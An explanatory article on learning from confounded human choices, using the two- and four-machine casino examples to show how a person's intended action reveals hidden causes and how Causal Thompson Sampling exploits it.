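# Learning from confounded human demonstrations, and what intended actions reveal

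## How hidden causes link a person's choices to their outcomes

Many learning systems train on records of what people did, such as which drug a doctor prescribed, when a driver braked, or which slot machine a gambler chose. The people in those records usually knew or felt something that nobody wrote down, and often it also affected how the choice turned out. An unrecorded cause of both an action and its result is called a *hidden confounder*. It can mislead a system that simply learns which actions were followed by good outcomes, because those outcomes may be due more to the circumstances in which people chose an action than to the action itself. But since the confounder also influences what a person is inclined to do, that inclination is evidence about the confounder. A learner that finds out the person's inclination before it acts may therefore do better than one that ignores it.

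The idea comes from *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015), which uses a drug as an example. Doctors prescribe an expensive drug mostly to their wealthier patients, who eat better and would have recovered without it. Poorer patients, who seldom receive it, tend to have less stable immune systems and react badly to it. The doctors know neither of these facts. Anyone who estimates the drug's effect from the doctors' records will overestimate it. A trial that assigns the drug by coin flip removes this bias because the flip doesn't depend on a patient's wealth.

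### Bandits and causal models

The 2015 work treats such choices as a *multi-armed bandit*, which *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls the simplest problem in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). An agent stands in a room with several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and plays them one at a time. Each play gives a *reward*, here 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and at the start the agent does not know how often each machine gives a win. A *policy* is the rule that picks the next machine from the history of past plays and rewards. A good policy uses some plays to find out which machine is best and the rest to play that machine. *Regret* is the gap between the policy's winnings and those of the best policy, which in the textbook version always plays the machine with the highest average reward. The same description fits a clinic, where each machine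 is a treatment and each play is a patient.

To say exactly what a hidden cause is, this literature uses Judea Pearl's *structural causal models*. As Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, set out the definition, a model has four parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- observed variables V;
- a function for each observed variable, which computes its value from other observed variables and from background variables;
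- a probability distribution over the background variables.

Drawing the background variables at random and running the functions in order produces one patient or one play. In a bandit, the observed variables are the action X and the reward Y. A background variable U is a hidden confounder when it is an input to both the function for X and the function for Y.

Observing people's choices changes none of the functions. The average reward among people who chose x themselves is the *observational reward*, E[Y | X = x]. Imposing a choice, written do(x) in Pearl's notation, replaces the function for X with the constant x and keeps everything else the same. The resulting average is the *interventional reward*, E[Y | do(x)], which a randomised trial measures.

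In a clinic example from Park and Lee, the treatment with the higher recovery rate in the clinic's records is the worse one for the population as a whole. Patients' ages are scaled from 0 to 1 and evenly spread. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, while on treatment 1 the cut-off is lower, say 0.3. The records show no recoveries on treatment 0, because everyone who received it was too old to recover on either treatment, and a 37.5% recovery rate on treatment 1 (0.3 out of 0.8). If the whole population received each treatment in turn, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. A randomised trial would show which treatment is better in this clinic, but Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl designed a case in which it would not.

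### The two-machine casino

A casino has studied its customers and found that it can predict which of two new machines, M1 or M2, a gambler will play from two facts together: whether the gambler is drunk (D = 1) or sober (D = 0), and whether the machine is blinking (B = 1) or not (B = 0). D and B are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and neither affects the other. The gambler leans towards M2 if exactly one of D and B is 1, and towards M1 otherwise. This rule can be written as D xor B ("exclusive or"), where 0 means M1 and 1 means M2. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) retells the story and adds a psychological explanation. In that version, the machines stand in pairs, one blinking and one quiet. Sober gamblers are shy and prefer the quiet one, while drunk gamblers prefer the blinking one. The gamblers are unaware of any of this.

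The new machines can sense whether a player is drunk, and the casino sets the payouts accordingly. These are the chances of winning, with the machine that the gambler leans towards in bold:

| Situation | Leans towards | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking (D = 0, B = 0) | M1 | **0.10** | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking (D = 0, B = 1) | M2 | 0.50 | **0.10** |
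| Drunk, not blinking (D = 1, B = 0) | M2 | 0.40 | **0.20** |
| Drunk, blinking (D = 1, B = 1) | M1 | **0.20** | 0.40 |

Each row comes up a quarter of the time, and in every row the machine that attracts the gambler is the worse one.

Consider first an observer who only watches the floor. Gamblers play M1 in the first and last rows, which are equally likely, so

E[Y | X = M1] = ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.15.

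The players at M2 come from the two middle rows:

E[Y | X = M2] = ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.15.

Now suppose that somebody sends gamblers to a machine regardless of what they want. A gambler sent to M1 is equally likely to be in any of the four rows, and the same goes for M2:

E[Y | do(M1)] = ¼ × (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) = 0.30

E[Y | do(M2)] = ¼ × (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40) = 0.30.

The law in the story requires slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. The state checks this by recruiting gamblers from the floor and paying them to play a machine picked at random. The casino set its payouts to pass this test exactly, but its ordinary customers win only half as often as the law requires. The inspectors correctly measured how often people win on randomly assigned machines, but ordinary customers choose their own machines, and those choices make them lose more often.

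Ordinary bandit algorithms do no better than the inspectors. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tried four standard ones: ε-greedy, which plays the best machine so far and occasionally a random one; UCB1, which plays the machine with the highest plausible estimated payout; Thompson sampling, which picks each machine with the probability that it is the best one; and EXP3, a method for payouts that an opponent may control. None of them found the right machine more often than a coin flip would, even after many plays. Because these algorithms choose on the basis of past wins and losses, which have no connection with whether the next gambler is drunk or the next machine is blinking, every play is a small randomised trial. The long-run average of these trials is 0.30 on either machine, so more data only makes the tie more certain.

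By the textbook definition, the algorithms have no regret, since neither machine beats the other on average. The 2015 simulations use a stricter standard, comparing each choice with the machine that is best given the drunkenness and the lights on that play. Measured this way, Thompson sampling fell about 150 wins short over 1,000 plays. The standard is fair even for a player who sees neither D nor B, because they can meet it by always switching away from the machine they first intended to play. This strategy wins 45% of the time.

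### What would have happened otherwise

A gambler who is about to play machine M1 and wonders whether M2 would pay more needs to know M2's average payout among people who were about to play M1. The average among M2's usual players can differ from this because they chose M2 in different circumstances. The average over everybody sent to M2 can also differ, because it includes people who were not about to play M1. In Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, the gambler's question belongs to the third level, *imagining*, above *seeing* and *doing*, because it concerns how things would have gone had a person acted differently.

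The *intended action*, X', is what the person was about to do, and the *executed action*, X, is what they end up doing. Y_x is the reward that would follow from executing x. The *intention-conditioned reward*, E[Y_x | X' = x'], is the average reward of doing x among people who were about to do x'. Notation and terms vary between papers. The 2015 paper uses X for both actions and refers to intention as "predilection" or "intuition", while *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) uses the statistical term "natural treatment value".

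When people act freely, X and X' coincide, so the observational reward already gives the payout for following one's inclination. In a trial the two come apart, and the usual trial keeps only X. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, describe ordinary randomisation as erasing the natural decision. What survives is an average over inclinations:

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ P(X' = x') × E[Y_x | X' = x'], summed over every x'.

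The casino's two machines tie at 0.30 because each average mixes two groups of gamblers. M1's average combines gamblers who wanted M1, who win there 15% of the time, with gamblers who wanted M2, who do much better on M1. M2's average is the same mixture with the groups exchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that the averages tie when machines are imposed on players, even though one machine is better once the player's natural choice is known.

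Nobody can play both machines on the same turn, so researchers long thought that experiments could not measure quantities of this kind. An experimenter can sometimes measure them by recording which machine a person is inclined to play before assigning one. Stensrud and colleagues find that rules that use this inclination, called the natural treatment value, can bring a considerable benefit when there is unmeasured confounding but are otherwise identical to the best conventional rules.

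In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) think that almost everything people observe in daily life may be confounded, but that acting is a good remedy. Someone who flips a switch at an arbitrary moment and sees the light come on can rule out a timer. A sceptic could still worry that the environment is manipulating the person's urge to flip the switch. Lange and Kording cite the casino paper as proof that this worry is mathematically sound, then argue that such adversaries are probably rare. That seems right about casinos that rig their payouts against people's inclinations, but confounding can also occur without an adversary, as in the example of the doctors and the expensive drug.

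### Whose inclination carries the information

In the casino, the gambler and the learner are the same person. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that confounding should normally not be a problem for a learner in this position. In their view, an agent that learns from its own experience is "transparent to itself", meaning that it has access to the causes of its own actions. No unobserved cause can then link those actions to the rewards, so the averages it records are already causal. This is hard to dispute for a program that computes its actions from its own inputs, but much less clear for people. The gamblers do not know what steers them, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee point to research in cognitive science on decisions whose reasons escape the people who make them. A learner's own inclination is therefore informative only to the extent that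 something the learner cannot inspect has shaped it.

A more common source of the intended action is a human adviser who is present when the decision is made. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe a shop that automates its stock orders. The software could ignore the manager's judgement and use only the stock level, or it could also consider the manager's intended order before deciding, an arrangement they call semi-autonomous. However, the intention can be difficult to obtain. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) recasts the drunk and sober gamblers as rich and poor patients, and cautions that a patient's inclination may be impossible to observe in practice.

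If nobody overrode a past demonstrator, the recorded actions are also the intended ones, so the learner knows the old intentions. But when the learner has to act in a new situation, the demonstrator is no longer there to form an intention. Schulte and Poupart discuss a driving system that learns from human drivers who were reacting to the tail light of the car in front, while the system's data contain only the positions and speeds of the other cars. They also compare an athlete, who knows about an injury when deciding whether to shoot, with a coach who sees the shot and its result but not the injury.

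### Learning from demonstrations

Two methods dominate learning from a demonstrator's choices. One is *behavioural cloning*, in which the learner fits a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from what the learner can observe, then takes the predicted action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that this method assumes the expert acts optimally. A learner that cloned the casino's customers without observing the drink or the lights could learn only that they split evenly between the machines.

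*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's choices. The learner can then maximise that reward in its own way. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the problem has no unique solution because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Neither method needs to observe rewards, whereas the bandit algorithms observe a reward after every play and sometimes an intention before it.

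*Objective fidelity* is the degree to which a learned reward or policy matches what the demonstrator wants, including after circumstances or inclinations change. A learner can predict the demonstrator's choices without achieving it. For example, the casino's gamblers want to win. A learner that could see whether they were drunk and how the machines were lit, but not the payouts, might infer that they enjoy bright machines when drunk and quiet ones when sober. It would then predict every choice they make and still be wrong about what they want.

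## Choosing an action in light of the action one was about to take

A learner that can see both intentions and rewards has the most to work with. On each turn it finds out the intended action x', picks the action to execute, and then observes the reward. An ordinary bandit algorithm makes no use of x'. It looks for the action with the highest interventional reward,

argmax over x of E[Y | do(x)],

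where "argmax over x" stands for the x that makes the expression after it as large as possible. The *intention-conditioned criterion* instead compares average rewards among people who share the same intention:

argmax over x of E[Y_x | X' = x'].

This rule gives a best action for each intention, whereas the ordinary rule gives a single best action for everybody. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl named it the "regret decision criterion" in 2015, the idea being that people can ask themselves in advance whether they would regret following their intuition. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee renamed it the "counterfactual decision criterion" in 2026.

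This rule uses the action one was about to take to choose the action one takes. It isn't circular, because the two are separate events and the first happens before the second. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) gives the example of a car whose driver, Doc, turns the wheel left or right. Rob, a computer in the wheel, senses Doc's choice and has the final say over where the car goes. Road conditions affect both Doc's choice and the risk of a crash, so Rob can learn something about the road from Doc's choice. The first event is Doc's turn of the wheel, and the second is the car's change of direction. Skalnes assumes that the road stays the same between the two events and that Rob senses the choice accurately.

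### The effect of treatment on the treated

The quantities in the criterion are older than bandit research. Park and Lee trace them to work by the economists James Heckman and Richard Robb in the mid-1980s on the *effect of treatment on the treated*. Someone evaluating a training course, for instance, may want to know what it did for the people who enrolled, which can differ from what it would do for everyone. For people who would choose action 1 of their own accord, the effect is

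E[Y_1 | X' = 1] − E[Y_0 | X' = 1].

With only two actions, the criterion depends on the sign of this difference. People who intend action 1 should take it if the difference is positive and switch to the other action if it is negative.

Economists usually ask this question about people who have already acted. In their reply to the conference reviewers, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl explain that a person can also ask it before acting, because the intention comes from the same factors that would have led to the action if the person had not stopped to think. The people who intend an action are therefore the same group as those who would have taken it.

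The first term of the difference requires no experiment because, by the *consistency* property, it equals the observational reward E[Y | X = 1]. In the example from the authors' reply, someone who takes a drug and recovers would also have recovered if an experimenter had assigned them the drug. The second term is harder to obtain because nobody in the records intended one action and executed the other. Park and Lee caution that a counterfactual can be clearly defined mathematically even when no available experiment can measure it. In the casino, however, the payout table already gives the second term.

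### Two casinos

A gambler who leans towards M1 is either sober at a quiet machine or drunk at a blinking one, and these situations are equally likely. M2 wins 50% of the time in the first and 40% in the second, so

E[Y_M2 | X' = M1] = ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.45,

compared with the observational reward of 0.15 for staying on M1. For gamblers who lean towards M2, the figures are the same with the machines exchanged. Everyone should switch, and those who do will win three times as often as those who follow their inclination. They will also win half as often again as people sent to a machine at random, who win 30% of the time.

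In that casino, neither free play nor a randomised trial favours either machine. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl also tried a second set of payouts, "Paradoxical Switching", where each favours a different one. The gamblers' habits are unchanged, and bold again marks the machine they lean towards:

| Situation | Leans towards | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | M1 | **0.40** | 0.60 |
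| Sober, blinking | M2 | 0.30 | **0.10** |
| Drunk, not blinking | M2 | 0.30 | **0.20** |
| Drunk, blinking | M1 | **0.40** | 0.60 |

Averaging the rows that share an intention gives the numbers that the criterion needs. The last line averages over everybody, as a randomised trial would:

| Group | Average on M1 | Average on M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards M1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Leans towards M2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
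| Everybody, machine imposed | 0.35 | 0.375 |

An observer on the casino floor would see M1's players win 40% of the time and M2's players 15%, and would recommend M1. In a trial, M2 would do slightly better, with a win rate of 37.5% against 35%, so the recommendation would be M2. Each recommendation is wrong for a different half of the gamblers. Those who lean towards M1 would win more often on M2, and those who lean towards M2 would win twice as often on M1.

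Players who follow their inclination earn ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.15 = 0.275 on average, and assigning everyone to the better single machine raises this to 0.375. Under the criterion, each group plays the machine it was not inclined to choose, and the average is ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.45. A player who could see the drunkenness and the lights would earn the same, because the same machine is better for everyone with a given inclination.

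### The intention as a measurement of the hidden cause

The casino calculations are instances of a general formula. Let u stand for a possible state of the hidden confounder, such as "drunk, blinking". The first step is to split the average by u:

E[Y_x | X' = x'] = Σ E[Y_x | U = u, X' = x'] × P(u | x'), summed over every u.

Now suppose that U includes every hidden cause that the intention and the reward share, and that an intention affects the reward only through the executed action. Once u is known, the intention then has nothing more to add about the reward, and X' = x' can drop out of the first factor. What remains is the average reward of doing x in state u:

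E[Y_x | X' = x'] = Σ E[Y | x, u] × P(u | x').

Bayes' rule gives the second factor:

P(u | x') = P(x' | u) × P(u) / Σ P(x' | v) × P(v), where the sum runs over every state v.

P(u) is how common state u is in general, and P(x' | u) is how often it leads people to intend x'. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the states add up to 1, is the probability that a person who intends x' is in state u. In the casino, all four states start at ¼. An intention to choose M1 rules out two of them and raises the other two to ½.

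The interventional reward is the same sum with P(u) as the weights, because a person sent to x could be in any state. In the observational reward, the weights are P(u | x), so the action the learner evaluates is also its evidence about u. With the intention-conditioned reward, the learner can use the intended action as evidence about u while evaluating the payout of a different action.

Schulte and Poupart answer a question of this kind in three steps: update beliefs about the hidden variables, replace the action, and predict the result. In their sports example, a player close to the goal shoots if healthy and doesn't shoot if injured. A shot scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper isn't, and each of them is healthy half the time. Suppose the player is about to hold back, and a coach who cannot see injuries is considering ordering a shot. The coach can infer from the player's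 reluctance that the player is injured. Ordering the shot would not change that, so the predicted chance of a goal is zero. Players who choose to shoot score half the time, and players ordered to shoot regardless of inclination score a quarter of the time, but neither figure takes this player's reluctance into account.

Real intentions are noisier. Suppose that the gamblers in the first casino lean as the casino expects only 80% of the time, and towards the other machine for unrelated reasons the rest of the time. After a lean towards M1, the two states that normally produce it now have a probability of 0.4 each, and the other two have 0.1 each. Switching to M2 then pays

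0.4 × (0.50 + 0.40) + 0.1 × (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.39,

compared with 0.21 for staying on M1. If the casino's prediction were right only half the time, the lean would contain no information about the state, and both machines would pay 0.30. The intention works like an instrument that measures U with some error, and it becomes less useful as the error grows.

### Informative but bad advice

The gamblers' intentions are useful to a learner even though the gamblers always pick the worse machine. The criterion requires only that people's intentions vary with something that affects the outcome, not that their judgement is good. If the casino swapped the payouts of the two machines in every row, gamblers would always lean towards the better machine and would win 45% of the time by following their inclination, but their intentions would be exactly as useful to a learner as before. Intentions would be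 useless if they were unrelated to which action is better.

Statisticians have reached the same conclusion about treatment decisions. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, cite an earlier proof that under some conditions the best rule always does the opposite of what the human would have done. They also describe the more familiar case, where doctors notice visual or auditory cues that are never recorded in a dataset, so their choices can reflect those cues even if they could not list them.

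A learner therefore doesn't need to decide in advance whether to trust the person. Suppose it learns that patients for whom a doctor intends surgery do better on medication. It can act on that without knowing whether the doctor is overconfident or is responding to a symptom that makes surgery risky. But this works only if the relationship between intentions and hidden causes stays the same, and a doctor who reads the results and becomes more cautious will form different intentions.

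### Why using the intention cannot lower the best average reward

Consider a learner that ignores intentions and always plays x. Its average reward is the interventional reward, which averages E[Y_x | X' = x'] over the groups with different intentions, weighted by P(x'). A learner that follows the criterion picks the best action separately in each group, so its average reward is

Σ P(x') × (the largest value of E[Y_a | X' = x'] over all actions a), summed over every x'.

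Both averages use the same weights, and in each group the largest value is at least as large as the value for x, because x is one of the available actions. The second average is therefore at least as large as the first. This is true whichever x the first learner plays, including the best one. Choosing at random among several actions would not help that learner, because a random mix does no better on average than the best action in it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove the result by noting that a learner that sees intentions can also use any policy that ignores them.

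The argument also covers people who act freely, because "do what the person intended" is also a rule that an intention-conditioned policy can follow. The best such policy is therefore never worse than leaving people alone, while the best imposed action can be. In the casino with swapped payouts, people would win 45% of the time by themselves and only 30% on whichever machine a trial recommended. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) makes this comparison for policies learned from past data. Its "super-policy" takes the existing decision-maker's recommended action as an input, so it can do at least as well as that decision-maker. The standard optimal policy may do worse, since the decision-maker's choices depend on information that the policy lacks.

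Knowing the intended action doesn't improve the choice when a single action is best, or tied for best, for every group. This is always the case without hidden confounding, because the intention is then unrelated to the reward each action would bring. E[Y_x | X' = x'] therefore equals E[Y | do(x)] for every x', so all the groups have the same best action.

Using intentions may also bring no gain, even when confounding is severe. In Park and Lee's clinic, the patients intended for treatment 0 are too old to recover on either treatment. Of those intended for treatment 1, half would recover on treatment 0 and 37.5% on treatment 1. Treatment 0 is therefore at least as good for both groups, so a learner that used the physicians' intentions would reach the same 40% recovery rate as one that gave everybody treatment 0. Skalnes notes more generally that independence between intention and reward is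 sufficient for a tie but not necessary. Hidden confounding makes a gain possible, but only if the best action depends on the intention.

All of this assumes that the true averages are known. A learner that doesn't know them must estimate them separately for every pair of intended and executed actions, so an uninformative intention can slow down learning.

### Is this only a contextual bandit?

In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees some information before each play, such as a patient's age, and learns which action is best for each value of it. One reviewer of the 2015 paper objected that if the player's intention can be measured before the play, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit. Another suggested the even simpler solution of replacing the casino's two machines with two options, "follow the intuition" and "go against it", and letting an ordinary bandit algorithm learn that the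 second pays more. That works in the casino because both groups should switch. If one group should switch and the other should stay, the learner needs separate estimates for each intention, which makes the problem a contextual bandit again.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl agreed that contextual methods can solve the problem by treating intent as a context, and wrote that this was "the essence of what we are proposing". They still claimed novelty for distinguishing intended from executed actions, for using observational data to give the algorithm a head start, and for building both into Thompson sampling.

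A different defence appears in a footnote to the 2015 paper. According to the footnote, not every variable is legitimate to condition on when there is confounding, and identifying the legitimate ones usually requires knowledge of the causal model, but a person's inclination is certainly legitimate in this setting. The warning is sensible for old records, where sorting people by the wrong variable can introduce a new bias. It applies much less to a bandit algorithm, which assigns the actions itself. If the algorithm observes a variable before each play and then randomises, it runs a fair trial within each value of that variable, whatever the variable is. A poorly chosen variable would waste plays, but it would not bias the comparison.

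The 2026 monograph by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee gives two further differences between an intended action and an ordinary context. First, an ordinary context stays the same whether people act freely or somebody imposes an action, while the intended action belongs to free behaviour and disappears when another action replaces it. Second, using the intention as a context requires a special kind of intervention, because standard online algorithms randomise the action and discard the person's inclination. Both differences concern only how a learner obtains the intention. Afterwards, the monograph's own algorithm runs a separate copy of UCB1 for each intended action, as a contextual bandit would.

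The consistency property gives a stronger reason to treat intentions as special. Suppose a casino has old records of each gambler's age, chosen machine and result. Hidden causes can still distort the results within an age group, so the average for thirty-year-olds who chose M1 may not be what a thirty-year-old sent to M1 would win on average. If the context is the intention instead, the recorded average is correct whenever the intended and executed actions are the same. The records don't need a separate entry for the intention, because gamblers who choose freely play the machine they intended to play. With two machines, there are four combinations of intended and executed action, and the records supply the averages for two of them before the learner has played at all. The contextual baseline in the 2015 experiments did not use the records in this way, and one reviewer asked why only the causal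 method had the benefit of them.

Unlike ages, intentions also depend on people's cooperation. Laurendeau and colleagues point out that when an algorithm makes all the decisions, people have little incentive to say what they would have done, or even to think about it. Their answers may also become less reliable after the algorithm repeatedly overrules them. That would violate the textbook contextual bandit's assumption that the learner's past choices do not affect the contexts it will see.

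So the reviewer was right that a learner given an accurate intention before each play needs only a contextual bandit. The causal analysis explains why the intention is worth recording and which of the old data remain valid. Someone designing a contextual bandit for a casino might think to record the lights and the time of day, but would be less likely to ask gamblers which machine they were about to play and then consider sending them to the other one.

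Schulte and Poupart raise a different doubt, about whether the intention would tell the learner anything new. They prove that it adds nothing once the learner observes every cause of the action, apart from random influences that affect only the action. The posterior formula shows that a learner that already knows D and B can work out which machine the gambler will lean towards, so the lean cannot change the learner's beliefs about D or B. The same applies to a program that examines its own planned action, if it knows the causes of its actions as fully as Schulte and Poupart expect. The criterion is unaffected in its most natural use, in which a program considers the intention of a human who has noticed or felt something that the program cannot observe.

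### The tickle defence

Philosophers had already debated a similar idea in connection with the *smoking-lesion problem*. In this imaginary case smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both an urge to smoke and a high risk of cancer, so smokers get cancer more often than other people. Someone who judges actions by what they would be evidence of seems to have a reason not to smoke, although abstaining cannot remove a lesion. In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells argued that the lesion influences the choice through the person's desires, which people can notice. Once a smoker has noticed the urge, or "tickle", smoking is no further evidence of the lesion. This argument became known as the *tickle defence*. In the notation used here, the lesion is U, the urge plays the part of X', and the decision to smoke is X. Among people with the same urge, those who smoke and those who don't have the same risk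 of cancer, so the correlation no longer counts against smoking. Eells used the urge to show that the act provides no further evidence, whereas a bandit learner uses the urge to choose the act. In the smoking case, knowing about the urge doesn't change which choice is better, because the urge indicates the same extra risk whether or not the person smokes. In the casino it does, because the urge also indicates which machine is better. One objection to the tickle defence is that a lesion might influence the choice in ways the smoker cannot feel, in which case smoking would still be evidence of the lesion. A learner that follows the intention-conditioned criterion avoids this difficulty because it chooses the executed action from the intended one alone, so the hidden cause can influence the choice only through the intention.

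## Interrupting a decision to measure what the alternative would have paid

To apply the intention-conditioned criterion, a learner must know how well a machine pays people who were about to play a different one. Records of free play don't include this information because everyone in them played the machine they intended to, and an ordinary trial doesn't record which machine each participant wanted to play.

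Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl proposed recording it. In *intention-specific randomisation*, an experimenter

1. stops a person just before they act;
2. records the action they were about to take (x');
3. picks an action at random (x) and has the person carry it out;
4. adds the reward to the average for that combination of x' and x.

Because the action in step 3 is random, gamblers who wanted M1 but went to M2 are no drunker on average than those who wanted M1 and stayed there. The averages therefore converge to the intention-conditioned rewards, E[Y_x | X' = x'].

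Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, proved that this works for any number of actions, and illustrated it with a casino that has four machines, numbered 0 to 3. The machines either all blink or all stay quiet. Sober gamblers lean towards machine 0 when the machines are quiet and machine 1 when they blink, while drunk gamblers lean towards 2 when they are quiet and 3 when they blink. All four situations are equally likely. After enough interruptions, the table of win rates would look like this:

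| About to play | Sent to 0 | Sent to 1 | Sent to 2 | Sent to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.20** | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | **0.20** | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | **0.20** | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | **0.20** |

Gamblers who play freely win 20% of the time. A randomised trial gives a 40% win rate for every machine, the average of each column. A gambler who always plays the machine after the one they intended to play, going from machine 3 back to 0, wins 60% of the time.

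In the bold cells, people do what they were about to do anyway. By the consistency property, ordinary play already supplies these averages, so an experimenter with good records has only the other twelve cells to fill. Estimating one win rate to within about five percentage points takes roughly 400 plays, so the twelve cells would need 4,800 plays, compared with 6,400 for the whole table. The experimenter would have to stop more people to study rare intentions. If only one gambler in a hundred wanted machine 3, it would take about a hundred stops to record a single play in the last row.

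### What an experiment can and cannot reach

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives the older argument against filling in such a table. It argues that no experiment can both see a person choose one action and make the same person take another, because the two contradict each other. This is true if the experimenter waits until the gambler has played M1. An experimenter who interrupts after the gambler has decided on M1, but before the gambler plays it, learns the same thing and can still have the gambler play a different machine.

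Raghavan and Bareinboim worked out how far this trick extends. They start from a physical constraint, that a person can go through each causal process only once. A patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and not take it, and even an antidote doesn't restore the original situation, because the patient may have developed a tolerance. Intention-specific randomisation satisfies the constraint, because the gambler forms one intention and the machine pays out once. But no experiment can show how many of the gamblers who lost on M1 would have won on M2 at the same moment, since the payout would have to happen twice. Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that goes through the variables in causal order and checks whether measuring a quantity would require giving any process two different inputs for the same person. They prove that it correctly identifies which such quantities an experimenter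 can sample.

This kind of data can also be collected without asking about intentions. In an example from the same paper, auditors suspect that software for issuing speeding tickets penalises certain car colours. A car's colour might also affect its speed, because other drivers react to it. The auditors therefore edit the footage so that the software receives an image of a red car, while the real car keeps its colour and speed. Park and Lee use the same reasoning to list a bandit algorithm's options, including interventions like this one only if the experimenter can carry them out.

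*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives an example of a quantity that no trial can measure: the probability that a person would develop diabetes at one level of physical activity but not at another. A researcher can still assume a value for it. Setting it to zero, for instance, means assuming that the change in activity never does harm.

Even when data on intentions don't determine a quantity exactly, they can narrow its range. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) studies this in general. In the first two-machine casino, a trial gives a 30% win rate on either machine. From that alone, the share of gamblers who would lose on M1 but win on M2 could be anything from 0, if the same people win on both, to 30%. But gamblers who lean towards M1 win 15% of the time there and 45% of the time on M2, so at least 30% of them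 would lose on M1 but win on M2. They make up half of all gamblers, so the lower limit for all gamblers rises from 0 to 15%.

### When old records and an ordinary trial are enough

Sometimes an experimenter can complete the table without interrupting anybody. With K actions, it has K² cells. Records of free choices fill K of these and also show how common each intention is. A randomised trial adds one equation per action, because the trial average for x is the average of E[Y_x | X' = x'] over the intentions. This leaves

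K² − K − K = K(K − 2)

cells undetermined. There are none for two actions, three for three actions and eight for four.

Take Paradoxical Switching, the two-machine casino where free play favours M1 and a trial favours M2. M2 wins 37.5% of the time in the trial and 15% of the time for people who choose it, and half of the gamblers lean towards each machine. Therefore

0.375 = ½ × E[Y_M2 | X' = M1] + ½ × 0.15,

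and the unknown cell is (0.375 − 0.075) / ½ = 0.60. The same calculation for M1 gives (0.35 − 0.20) / ½ = 0.30 for gamblers who lean towards M2. The inspectors and the customers who watched the floor could have pooled their figures and found the best policy before anyone ran a new experiment. To follow it, they would still have to know which machine each gambler was about to play. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl mention that algebra suffices for two actions and present the interruption as the general method, although both of their main simulations have only two machines.

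The algebra works only if the records and the trial describe the same kind of people, and it can magnify small errors. If only 5% of gamblers leaned towards M1, an error of one percentage point in M2's trial average would become a twenty-point error in the cell for those gamblers.

With four machines, the records and the trial don't determine how often each machine pays gamblers who intended to play a different one. Machine 0 wins 20% of the time for those who choose it and 40% in the trial, so the other three cells in its column must add up to 1.40, but any one of them could be anything from 0 to 1. If 0.60 and 0.30 were swapped throughout the table, gamblers who choose freely would still win 20% of the time and those sent to a random machine 40%, so only data that include intentions can distinguish the two tables. The best choice would change, however. Gamblers should now move back one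 machine instead of on to the next, and anyone who followed the old advice would win 30% of the time instead of 60%.

### Causal Thompson Sampling

A trial that fills all the cells evenly uses many plays on machines already known to be bad. The 2015 paper therefore builds the idea into Thompson sampling. Ordinary Thompson sampling counts each machine's wins and losses, uses the counts to draw a random plausible win rate for each, and plays the machine with the highest draw. Machines with few plays have widely varying draws, so they still get played sometimes. *Causal Thompson Sampling* keeps separate counts for each intention and makes two further changes.

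Before the first play, the algorithm fills the matching cells from the records. On every play, it compares its estimates for following and for going against the intention, and shrinks the draw for the option with the lower estimate in proportion to the difference. For example, if the estimates are 0.15 for staying and 0.45 for switching, it multiplies the draw for staying by 1 − 0.30, or 0.70. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl justify this weighting by the faster learning they saw in simulations and offer no proof.

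They compared the algorithm with ordinary Thompson sampling and with a version that uses the intention as a context but has neither of the two additions. These are the average regrets over 1,000 repetitions of 1,000 plays each:

| Casino | Ignores intentions | Intention as context | Causal Thompson Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two-machine casino | 150.47 | 11.03 | 0.94 |
| Paradoxical Switching | 83.56 | 13.39 | 4.71 |

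Most of the improvement comes from knowing the intention at all. In the first casino, any algorithm that ignores it loses 0.15 wins per play, or 150 over 1,000 plays. In Paradoxical Switching, such an algorithm loses at least 0.45 − 0.375 = 0.075 wins per play, so it cannot avoid 75 of the 83.56.

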